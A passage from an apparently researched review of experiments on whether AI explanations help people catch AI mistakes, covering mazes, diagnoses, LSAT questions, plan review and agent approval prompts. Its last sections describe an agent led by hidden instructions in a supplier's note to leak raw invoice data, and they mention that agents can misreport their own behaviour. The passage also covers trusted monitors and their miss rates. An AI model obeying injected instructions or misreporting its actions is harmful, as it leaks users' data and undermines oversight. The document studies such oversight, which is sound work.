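On hard mazes, highlighted paths clearly reduced overreliance on the AI, and they did so again in the 114-person experiment that varied the bonus. On easy and medium mazes there was no clear effect, but the intervals are wide enough to include a fairly large one. Written directions did no better than no explanation at any difficulty level, even though they described the same path as the highlights. The directions gave participants the information they needed to catch the AI's mistakes, but to use it they had to follow a long list of turns across the maze.

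Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a choice between costs and benefits. A person can accept the suggestion, solve the maze alone, or check the explanation. Checking becomes attractive when it takes much less effort than solving, and when a mistake costs enough to matter. In a simplified version of the account, checking is worthwhile when:

chance that the AI is wrong × loss from accepting a wrong answer > effort of checking

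If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, someone who catches every mistake and solves those mazes alone earns an average of 10 extra cents per maze when the bonus is 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent when it is 1 cent. The amounts participants would give up for explanations were also consistent with this account. In the last study, 76 people could trade some of their reward for an explanation, and they gave up more for highlights than for written directions, and more on medium mazes than on easy ones.

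By the same formula, the 50-cent bonus would justify only half a cent's worth of effort if the AI were wrong 1% of the time. Reviewers of a very reliable planner therefore have little reason to check any one plan, unless the planner's rare mistakes are very harmful and some of that harm falls on the reviewers.

In a small exploratory study, the highlight turned blue after the path crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But the experimenters' program needed the location of the crossing to change the highlight's colour, and a planner with that information wouldn't have proposed the path. The result is better evidence for using a separate program to check plans and mark the faulty step than for using the planner's own explanations.

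Every wrong suggestion in these studies also had a visibly faulty explanation, but a bad plan can have an explanation with no faulty step, as the switch to chloramine did. The researchers say they don't know whether their findings extend to open-ended tasks or uncertain outcomes, which most plans involve. Even for simpler tasks, Vasconcelos said in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), developers have few techniques whose explanations are substantially easier to check than the task is to do, and may need to build more.

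### What an explanation is worth to a decision

An explanation can change a reviewer's beliefs without changing any decision. In the example with a 70% prior, a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should approve any plan that is more likely good than bad. Every plan meets that standard, whether its explanation is convincing (a 72% chance that the plan is good) or not (54%), so the reviewer approves them all and accuracy stays at 70%. The check does change decisions, because a plan that fails it is probably bad. Approving only plans that pass raises accuracy by 14.5 points, to 84.5%.

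If approving a bad plan loses five times what approving a good one gains, a plan should be at least 83% likely to be good before a reviewer approves it. The reviewer should then reject every plan that doesn't pass the check, however convincing its explanation is. The explanation would be useful only to a reviewer whose threshold is between 54% and 72%.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, build a general framework on this idea, in which an explanation is worth whatever improvement it makes to the expected result of a decision. They distinguish three quantities:

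- The theoretic value is how much better an ideal reasoner would decide with all the information about each case than with only the overall odds.
- The human-complementary value is the part of this improvement that people's unaided decisions don't already capture.
- The behavioural value is the improvement that real people show when experimenters give them the explanation.

They prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has the AI's inputs and its answer, if the explanation is computed from those alone. Such a reasoner could have worked it out unaided. But the ideal reasoner also knows exactly how the inputs relate to the outcome, and a weaker reviewer doesn't. An explanation can still help real people by pointing them to facts they overlooked or sparing them a calculation. It can't do much for somebody who knows nothing about the subject, because that person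 has no basis for judging either the answer or the explanation. Such a person would need something more direct, such as the probability that the AI is right.

To test the framework, Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed two earlier studies. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the improvement available to an ideal reasoner, which left explanations a lot of room to help. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with highlighted words and by 8 with similar examples. In the second, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already captured, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. The researchers argue that one could have predicted this failure by running a pilot without explanations.

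Even highlighting words at random raised accuracy by 7 points in the hotel study. The intervals for random and real highlights overlap, so much of the gain from real highlights may have had nothing to do with what they conveyed. A framework that measures the information in an explanation can show whether there is room for improvement, but any improvement observed may have a cause other than that information.

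Guo, Ustun and Hullman also reject Fok and Weld's claim that explanations have to be verifiable. A note that the planner often goes wrong in cities with old pipes wouldn't let a reviewer verify a particular plan, but it could prompt them to use what they know about the city. The objection is fair and fits the Bayesian account, which requires only that the information be more common with good plans than with bad ones, or the reverse. Verification is one way to get such information, and it has the advantage that the reviewer needn't trust the planner.

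How much an explanation helps depends as much on what the reviewer already knows as on what the planner knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that an AI can be very useful to a novice and almost useless to an expert who has the same information, and that greater accuracy won't help the expert if the AI improves only at what the expert already does well. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that nineteen students judged answers to competition-level mathematics problems correctly 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them, while language models that had to judge without reasoning first improved from 55% to 85% with justifications. So justifications can help weak reviewers a great deal, at least on problems whose steps they can follow.

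Developers can also design explanations around what people miss. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) first recorded people's unaided decisions and estimated which information would improve them. A standard explanation shows how much each feature contributed to the AI's prediction. Theirs also showed how much each feature contributed to the information that people's own decisions lacked. In an online experiment, people who saw both kinds of contribution reduced their errors more than people who saw only the standard explanation. For plans, this would mean finding out which dangers reviewers tend to overlook and listing those first, so that lead wouldn't end up in the middle of a long list.

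### Source passages and cited clues

Two experiments from 2026 compared support that people could check with support that they had to take more on trust. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to vet answers that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer but no article. The researchers told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, but it sometimes pointed out the mistake instead.

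Average accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the passages and 80.8% with the explanation, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Acceptance was 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5%. Together, these averages imply roughly how often people accepted right and wrong answers, because acceptance minus accuracy equals 0.6 × *B* − 0.3 when 30% of the answers are wrong:

| Support | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Time per correct judgement |
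|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 65 points | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 65 points | 33 seconds |
| Written explanation | 98% | 60% | 39 points | 25 seconds |

The gap in accuracy was modest, but people who read the explanation were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted nearly every right answer and more than half of the wrong ones. If they accepted answers at the same rates when half the answers were wrong, their accuracy would fall to about 69%, while people with the passages would stay at about 82%. The passages saved time and preserved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they also led people to reject more right answers.

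The differences were larger for answers that summarised or combined several facts than for simple ones such as a location, and an explanation of consequences is more like a summary. But the comparison put written explanations at a disadvantage. The model was told to defend wrong answers, while participants believed that a different AI was checking those answers. Participants also couldn't consult the source. People may do better with both an explanation and the source. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which explanations didn't increase overreliance and participants often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

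An explanation can also cite evidence. In Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), *AI, Take the Wheel*, 23 experienced trivia players worked in teams with 16 AI systems over 24 games. On each question where they cooperated, the team first agreed on its own answer, then saw two AIs' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then made a final decision. Teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards. They abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

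Gor and colleagues then looked at which features of an explanation were associated with the AI's answer being correct and which with players choosing that answer. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs that the AI was right, but players were drawn to quotations and to wording that resembled the question. Grounding in evidence was the only feature that ranked near the top for both.

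These are correlations, so the better AI systems may just have cited more clues. Explanations also seem to have prompted few of the teams' revisions. The researchers attributed only 4.4% of revisions to explanations and 54.8% to agreement between the AIs. And if players respond to the mere presence of quotations, a planner that learns to please reviewers could add them to its bad plans. A citation helps only if the reviewer might look it up and the source would show when the plan is wrong.

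## Do explanations raise accuracy or only acceptance?

Early studies of AI explanations often found that they improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, cautioned that these improvements had appeared only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the person working with the AI. In that situation, agreeing with the AI more often raises people's accuracy.

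One study paired people with an AI that was about as accurate as they were, on three sets of problems. A person and an AI of similar accuracy can do better together than either does alone, as long as they make different mistakes and the person can tell whose answer to use. The pairs were more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations didn't increase this advantage. Explanations did make people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Later experiments have mostly found the same rise in acceptance, though a few have also found large gains in accuracy.

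### The average effect

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the results of 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). People who had an AI's answer with an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help. Most of this gain probably came from the answer, because in the studies that compared an explained answer with the answer alone, the explanation added 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants).

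The standard deviation here measures how much scores vary between participants. If it were 12 percentage points, an invented but plausible figure, the explanation would add about one point, raising a participant's score from 70 correct decisions in 100 to 71. A randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

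Even this average may be too high. In studies with a low risk of bias, the added effect was 0.05, with an interval that includes zero. It was 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk of bias. Researchers commonly left out details of how they had assigned people to groups, or removed participants after assigning them. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07 and its interval just includes zero.

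Haag pooled only accuracy, which can rise just because people accept the AI's answers more often. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and explanations make people two percentage points more likely to accept any answer it gives, right or wrong. Accuracy then rises by one percentage point, which would be enough to produce the whole pooled effect.

The meta-analysis also covered only classification tasks, in which people choose between fixed labels and each choice is right or wrong. The explanations listed the features that had influenced the AI, showed similar examples, or described small changes to the case that would have changed the AI's answer. No type did reliably better than the others, and none is much like an account of what a plan will cause.

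### When the advice is right and when it is wrong

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues ran an experiment in which 257 medical students in China made 3,855 diagnoses. For each case, a student divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from an OpenAI language model, and then divided the points again. The model was right about 73% of the time. Around half of the students also read the model's clinical reasoning. "Accuracy" in this experiment means the probability that a student assigned to the correct diagnosis.

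According to the abstract, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The paper is a working draft, and its main results show larger changes. Accuracy rose 6.3 points with right advice, from 87.4% to 93.7%, and fell 4.9 points with wrong advice, from 14.3% to 9.4%. The net gain that Khanna and colleagues report, about 3.2 points, fits the main results better than the abstract. In both versions, explanations helped when the advice was right and hurt when it was wrong, so their average effect depends on how often the model is right. They would stop helping on average if the model were right less than about 44% of the time by the main results, or 52% by the abstract.

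Most of the effect came from cases where the student and the model disagreed. Explanations raised final accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4% when the student started with the wrong diagnosis and the advice was right, but lowered it from 35.7% to 21.3% when the student started with the right diagnosis and the advice was wrong. Students already gave the model too much credit without explanations. From the changes in students' probabilities, Khanna and colleagues estimated that students treated right advice as if it came from a model with 84% accuracy, and wrong advice as if it came from one with 76% accuracy. Explanations raised these estimates to 88% and 79%.

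Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 10 points among the quarter of students who were most accurate beforehand, but by only 2.6 points among the least accurate quarter. The weakest students had little room to fall, because they put only 9% on the correct diagnosis even when the wrong advice came without an explanation. Their smaller drop therefore gives little reason to think that weak reviewers are safer from persuasive explanations.

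Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a milder version of this pattern among 240 people judging the prices of used cars with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. With explanations, people followed its correct advice more often (74.6% of the time, versus 69.9% without) and overrode its wrong advice slightly less often (37.7%, versus 40.0% without), though the second difference could be due to chance. At those rates, people's accuracy rises from about 62% to 65%.

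Some participants also saw two separate assessments of each car, one based on its photographs and one on its specifications. When the assessments agreed, people followed the AI's overall advice more often. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Participants couldn't have known this, and agreement between two sources is usually some evidence that they are right. Disagreement might have prompted participants to look harder, but it didn't change their decisions.

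A planner's explanations would normally be prose, which a developer can ask a language model to make as persuasive as they like. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether an explanation's persuasiveness matters. They had 320 people predict either whether somebody's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt. Three quarters of the participants also read its explanation, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

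Accuracy didn't differ measurably between the groups. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect, while extremely persuasive ones made people slower to decide and seem to have put them off. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy didn't rise even though the AI was usually right. So developers don't have to ask for persuasive writing to get more acceptance.

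### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

The largest gain appears in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers three studies with university students. Two of the studies used visual puzzles in which people work out the rules behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing shape from eight options. In the first of these, 27 students attempted up to 16 puzzles each. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their answer after each step.

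| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation was either a text by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had affected another AI's answer. Explanations made participants more confident, by a small but statistically significant amount, without making them more accurate. On the puzzles the AI got wrong, participants were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation.

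The second study gave ten hard puzzles to 100 students in five groups. The AI was right on six of the ten. Students working alone got 24.6% right, and those who saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Scores did not differ significantly between students who saw only the answer and those who also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option. Students who read a written explanation corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. With 20 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, and the comparison is rough because the groups had different puzzles and answers from different AIs.

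For the third study, Cohen and colleagues switched to logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools. Each question asks about the reasoning in a short written argument and offers four answers. Eighty students in four groups answered ten questions, and the AI, ChatGPT-5, again got six right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
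|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

A student who agreed with the AI every time would have scored 60%. Students who saw only its answers scored lower, and students who read its explanations scored higher, so greater acceptance can't account for the whole gain. Of the 24 points gained, 16 came from accepting right answers more often and 8 from correcting wrong ones more often. Even so, students who read the explanations failed to correct 52.5% of the AI's errors.

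I would not expect the exact figures to hold up.

Each group had only 20 people, and everyone answered the same ten questions. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. Still, a 24-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that words explain arguments better than they explain visual patterns. A reader can compare each sentence of an LSAT explanation with the argument on the page. But the reader has to translate a sentence about a pattern back into shapes to check it, which may take nearly as much work as solving the puzzle. The maze experiments, where drawn paths helped and written directions didn't, fit this account. The puzzle explanations may also have been worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is older and weaker than ChatGPT-5, and it had so much trouble counting shapes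 that the researchers supplied the counts for some puzzles.

The researchers also used different prompts for the two tasks. For the puzzles, they asked the model to explain its best choice. For the LSAT, they asked it to comment briefly on each of the four options and how it related to the argument. Comments on the options the model rejects may give the reader a reason to prefer one of those options, just as an explanation that includes the case against a plan may give a reviewer a reason to reject it.

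Expert-written explanations raised accuracy by only 7 points on the same questions, which suggests that the type of task isn't the only factor. These explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who took the ones for correct options from an exam-preparation guide and wrote the ones for incorrect options themselves, matching the guide's tone and brevity. The explanations for wrong answers therefore looked much like those for right ones. Nobody had polished ChatGPT-5's explanations in this way, and its reasoning for wrong answers may have contained flaws that students could see. If students became more accurate by spotting those flaws, the gain could shrink as models produce more convincing explanations for wrong answers.

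### Right answers with wrong reasons

An AI can also give good advice and explain it badly. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The AI's advice was always right, but for one group the researchers had GPT-4o write explanations that didn't match the advice, such as ones that pointed to features of a different style. Afterwards, everyone classified six more buildings without help.

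| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice with incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% |

Because the advice was always right, accuracy with the AI's support is just the rate at which people accepted the advice. People who read incorrect explanations accepted it 86% of the time, which is not reliably different from the rate for the group that saw no explanations. A reason that didn't fit the answer rarely led them to reject the advice, even though they could click a button to see a description of each style. It's doubtful that most of them were using the explanations to test the advice.

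The explanations did affect what people learned. In the final round, the group given correct explanations scored 9 points higher than the group given incorrect ones, although the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.085). People who had read incorrect explanations also described the styles less accurately than people who had seen only the advice, scoring 54.6% against 62.4% when a language model graded their answers. A reviewer of plans could similarly approve a good plan but come away with a false belief about why it works, which could mislead them about the next plan.

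### Finding out who was right

People might learn to use explanations better if they found out afterwards whether the AI had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for signs of this in 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. In those studies, people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone.

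When people received explanations but no feedback on outcomes, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48 worse). When they received both, they did 0.30 better (95% interval 0.18 worse to 0.48 better). In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

A plausible reason is that feedback lets people learn how often the AI's explanations accompany right answers, so they can start to discount the kinds of argument that keep turning out wrong. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared otherwise identical groups with and without it, so the difference may come from the tasks or the AIs. Berger and colleagues also compared the pairs with the better of the person and the AI, rather than with the same people working without explanations.

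The experiment on persuasive writing is a counterexample. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't raise accuracy. Twenty decisions may be too few to learn from, but reviewers of plans would often get even less feedback, since they never find out whether a plan they rejected would have worked.

### How much of the gain is acceptance

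The experiments are easier to compare if we suppose that the AI had been right exactly half the time and that people had still responded to right and wrong advice at the observed rates. Accepting all the advice would then score 50%, so indiscriminate acceptance moves every score towards 50%.

| Experiment | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Used cars | 55% | 56% |
| Medical diagnoses | 51% | 52% |
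| LSAT questions | 45% | 68% |

In the first two experiments, the gain almost disappears, so explanations seem to have mostly raised acceptance. The LSAT result of 68%, however, is well above what acceptance alone could produce. These comparisons are rough because the medical figures use the main results and are probabilities rather than decisions, and because people might have behaved differently with a less accurate AI.

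Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found another exception. They asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting incomes and classifying biographies with an AI's help. Showing how much each feature had contributed to the AI's prediction increased overreliance, while showing two similar past cases, with the AI's predictions and the true answers, reduced it. People who saw the past cases also did better than either people or the AI alone. If the AI had got a similar case wrong, participants could see a specific reason to doubt it. The study was small, most participants had experience with machine learning, and Chen and colleagues cite another experiment in which explanations based on examples did worse than those based on features.

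So the claim that explanations only raise trust is too strong, and "trust" is a poor name for what changes. In the LSAT study, participants' trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the kinds of support, although their accuracy did. In the first puzzle study, confidence rose without any increase in accuracy. An organisation that asks its reviewers whether explanations make them more confident in their decisions will learn little about whether those decisions have improved.

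In both exceptions, people could compare the AI's answer with a written argument or a past case with a known result. An LSAT question also contains everything a reader needs to settle it, unlike a plan to change a city's water treatment.

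## What happens when people review AI plans and agent actions?

Some plans contain everything a reader needs to judge them. In the gripper problem, a standard puzzle in research on automated planning, a robot with two grippers must carry balls to particular rooms, and a patient reader can work out whether a plan succeeds by following its steps. Most of what AI agents do can't be judged from the plan alone. An agent that sends email or edits files acts on things the reviewer may not see, and it often asks for approval in the middle of other work. What reviewers see greatly affects their judgments in both settings, but the clearest gains have come from accounts that the planner didn't write.

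### Plans for a robot with two grippers

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people accept or reject gripper plans. Each person judged two plans from each of four planners. One was a conventional search program whose plans were always right. The other three were versions of the language model GPT-4o whose plans were right half the time. One version gave only the plan, another added an explanation, and the third let people choose a step and have the model rewrite the plan from there.

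On average, people judged 1.52 of the 2 plain plans correctly (76%) and 1.76 of the 2 explained ones (88%), a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.020). But this is weak evidence that planners' explanations help, because the researchers wrote the explanations by hand and included whether each plan was correct. For example, participants might read that a plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4 from room 4 to room 1. They were therefore told whether an explained plan was correct before they judged it, but learned this about a plain plan only after judging it.

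Someone who believed every explanation would have scored 2 out of 2, so it is odd that participants still got 12% of these plans wrong. A planner that knew its plan had missed a step would presumably have added it, so the experiment is closer to a test of a separate checking program, like the maze highlights that turned blue when a path crossed a wall.

Rewriting may have made people less accurate. On average, they judged 1.38 of the 2 rewritten plans correctly. Their trust in the planner that rewrote its plans averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 for the plain planner. Neither difference was significant, but Chen and colleagues suspect that participants expected the planner to correct itself and so examined its plans less critically.

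### Plans for everyday errands

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plans that came without an explanation or a verdict. The researchers gave 248 people from an online panel a GPT-3.5-turbo assistant for six simulated errands: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant wrote a numbered plan for each errand and then turned each main step into one action. About half of the participants could edit the plans. Whether or not they could edit plans, about half could approve or correct each action as the assistant carried out the plan.

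The researchers rated three of the original plans as sound and three as flawed. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome, and scored an answer as calibrated if it trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average score was 0.50 or 0.51 in all four groups, and a person who trusted all of the original plans would also have scored 0.50. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, the figures for individual errands work out to about 87% trust in both the sound and the flawed plans. If trust had counted as approval, their discrimination would have been zero.

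This is a little harsh on the participants, because the researchers' ratings of the plans were poor predictors of the results. The credit-card plan counted as flawed, but the assistant got the right result 78% of the time when it worked from that plan unaided. The plan for Japan counted as sound, but the assistant succeeded only 6% of the time, usually because it chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants therefore had reason to trust the credit-card plan and to be somewhat wary of the one for Japan. When He and colleagues compared people's trust in the execution with the actual results, the average score was about 0.65, again with no significant difference between the groups.

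Editing helped with one errand. The currency plan put two transactions in one step, so the assistant carried out only one of them and always failed with the unedited plan. With editing, it succeeded 10% to 13% of the time. The tutorial had covered this kind of flaw, but most people left it in place. Editing also damaged good plans. When the assistant carried out the alarm plan unsupervised, it succeeded 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% of the time with people's edited versions. Supervising the assistant's actions worked better for the trip to Japan. It raised success from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan, because they could reject the wrong itinerary.

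A list of steps in plain English is easy to read, but the reader still has to predict what the assistant will do with each step. He et al. suggest showing the predicted action next to each step, so people can see what an edit would change. This would be a small explanation of consequences, but they didn't test it.

### Approving the next action

Agents often ask permission for one action at a time, and an action that looks harmless can be dangerous because of what came before it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent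 is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that it would break the user's instruction.

Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer approved or denied 12 requests, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the requested actions would have violated the user's instructions. The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier actions in time order. The fourth gave the same facts as the third and stated their combined consequence directly above the buttons. In the invoice example, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor.

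| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Discrimination | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 37 points | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 47 points | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55 points | 39 seconds |
| Statement of combined consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 62 points | 33 seconds |

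Unlike the gripper explanations, the statement didn't include a verdict, so reviewers had to compare the consequence with the user's instructions themselves. They also got better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, mostly by catching more of the unsafe ones, and refused only slightly more harmless requests. This is close to what a good consequence explanation should do.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the plain prompt and the full log, about half when the exact arguments were added and half when the instructions and history were added. The experiment can't separate the effects of the instructions and the history because it added them together. Unsafe approvals fell another 8.3 points when reviewers saw a statement that organised the same facts around their consequence. After adjustment for differences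 between participants and scenarios, this last change was −7.9 points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8, so the statement might have had no effect on unsafe approvals. Reviewers also decided about five seconds faster with the statement than with the log.

When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the statement, the same number as with the log. One might have expected the statement to help most in these cases. Thirty decisions are too few to settle the matter, but Hossain and colleagues think a single sentence may compress such a chain too much, and that reviewers may need a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

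The benefit would also look different if unsafe requests were rare. Suppose one request in a hundred is unsafe and people respond as they did in the experiment. Out of 1,000 requests, reviewers with the plain prompt would approve 5.5 unsafe ones and refuse about 83 harmless ones. With the statement, they would approve 2.4 unsafe ones and refuse about 140 harmless ones. Adding the statement is worthwhile if an unsafe approval does at least 19 times as much harm as a needless refusal. A leaked customer database easily does that much harm, but a misfiled note probably doesn't.

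### Ticks beside the agent's requirements

A display can also organise an agent's finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and records its actions in a long trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, people used the agent with its existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. The relevant facts were hard to find among everything else on the display.

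The second study compared three kinds of summary. When the agent's result was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text that linked to its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But many people who accepted a wrong result said they did so because the agent's process seemed sensible, and the flowchart drew the most attention to the process.

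The researchers therefore added the requirements and assumptions to a new display. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. An assumption might be that the family didn't live in Washington State, which affects the price. Clicking on an item led to the relevant part of the trace. In the third study, each person judged four results with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the results were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the averages in the paper.

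| | Original display | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong results accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a right result (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Time taken to reject a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

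The difference in accuracy comes to two decisions out of 48, and both concerned results that were right. People accepted just as many wrong results with the new display as with the original. With the original display, they were less confident when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a right one, but this difference disappeared with the new display. An organisation that asked reviewers to escalate the cases they felt unsure about would therefore have caught fewer mistakes with the new display. These findings come from only 12 people, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero.

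The ticks are a likely cause. The researchers filled in the display by hand from the agent's own trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. One participant complained that the agent seemed 100% confident about every tick. Listing assumptions seems more useful, because it shows reviewers what might not be true. Participants praised the lists, and a few used them to find errors.

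### Who supplies the account

The new display and the consequence statement both organised facts for the reviewer, but the facts came from different sources. In Hossain and colleagues' design, a separate program called a trusted monitor records the agent's actions and tracks which files the agent made from which others. The monitor never reads the agent's description of its own work. This matters because agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

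The studies can't establish whether the independent source explains why one display reduced unsafe approvals and the other didn't reduce mistaken acceptances. They used different tasks and participants, and neither compared an independent account with the agent's own account of the same events. Hossain and colleagues also showed their volunteers only statements that were true by design. They say the next study should include wrong or incomplete statements to test whether reviewers notice them.

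They did test the monitor separately, on 120 scripted violations. It detected 107, missed 7 and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide on the other 6. It detected 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 64% when some of the agent's actions went unrecorded. For a rough estimate of how this affects reviewers, suppose they approve 24.2% of unsafe requests when the monitor detects the violation, and 55.0%, as with the plain prompt, when it doesn't. They would then approve 27.5% of unsafe requests if the monitor detects 89% of violations, and about 35% if it detects 64%, which is more than they approved with a complete log and no statement. The real figure could be higher, because a reviewer who is used to seeing warnings may take the absence of one as reassurance.

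The one piece of direct evidence about the source concerns a machine reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that approves or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. It reports that the model did worse when it could also read the agent's own messages and the results its tools returned.

The monitor can also act without a reviewer. When Hossain and colleagues let it block any action it judged a violation or couldn't assess, the number of attack runs in which one agent caused unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. If a program can recognise a violation this reliably, letting it block the action may be better than having it write a sentence for a person to read. The person can then deal with cases where the evidence is incomplete or the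 instruction is ambiguous.

### Approval fatigue

The volunteers in the approval study made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes. People who work with agents all day make many more and develop approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that people judge plans well either, since both figures measure only acceptance.

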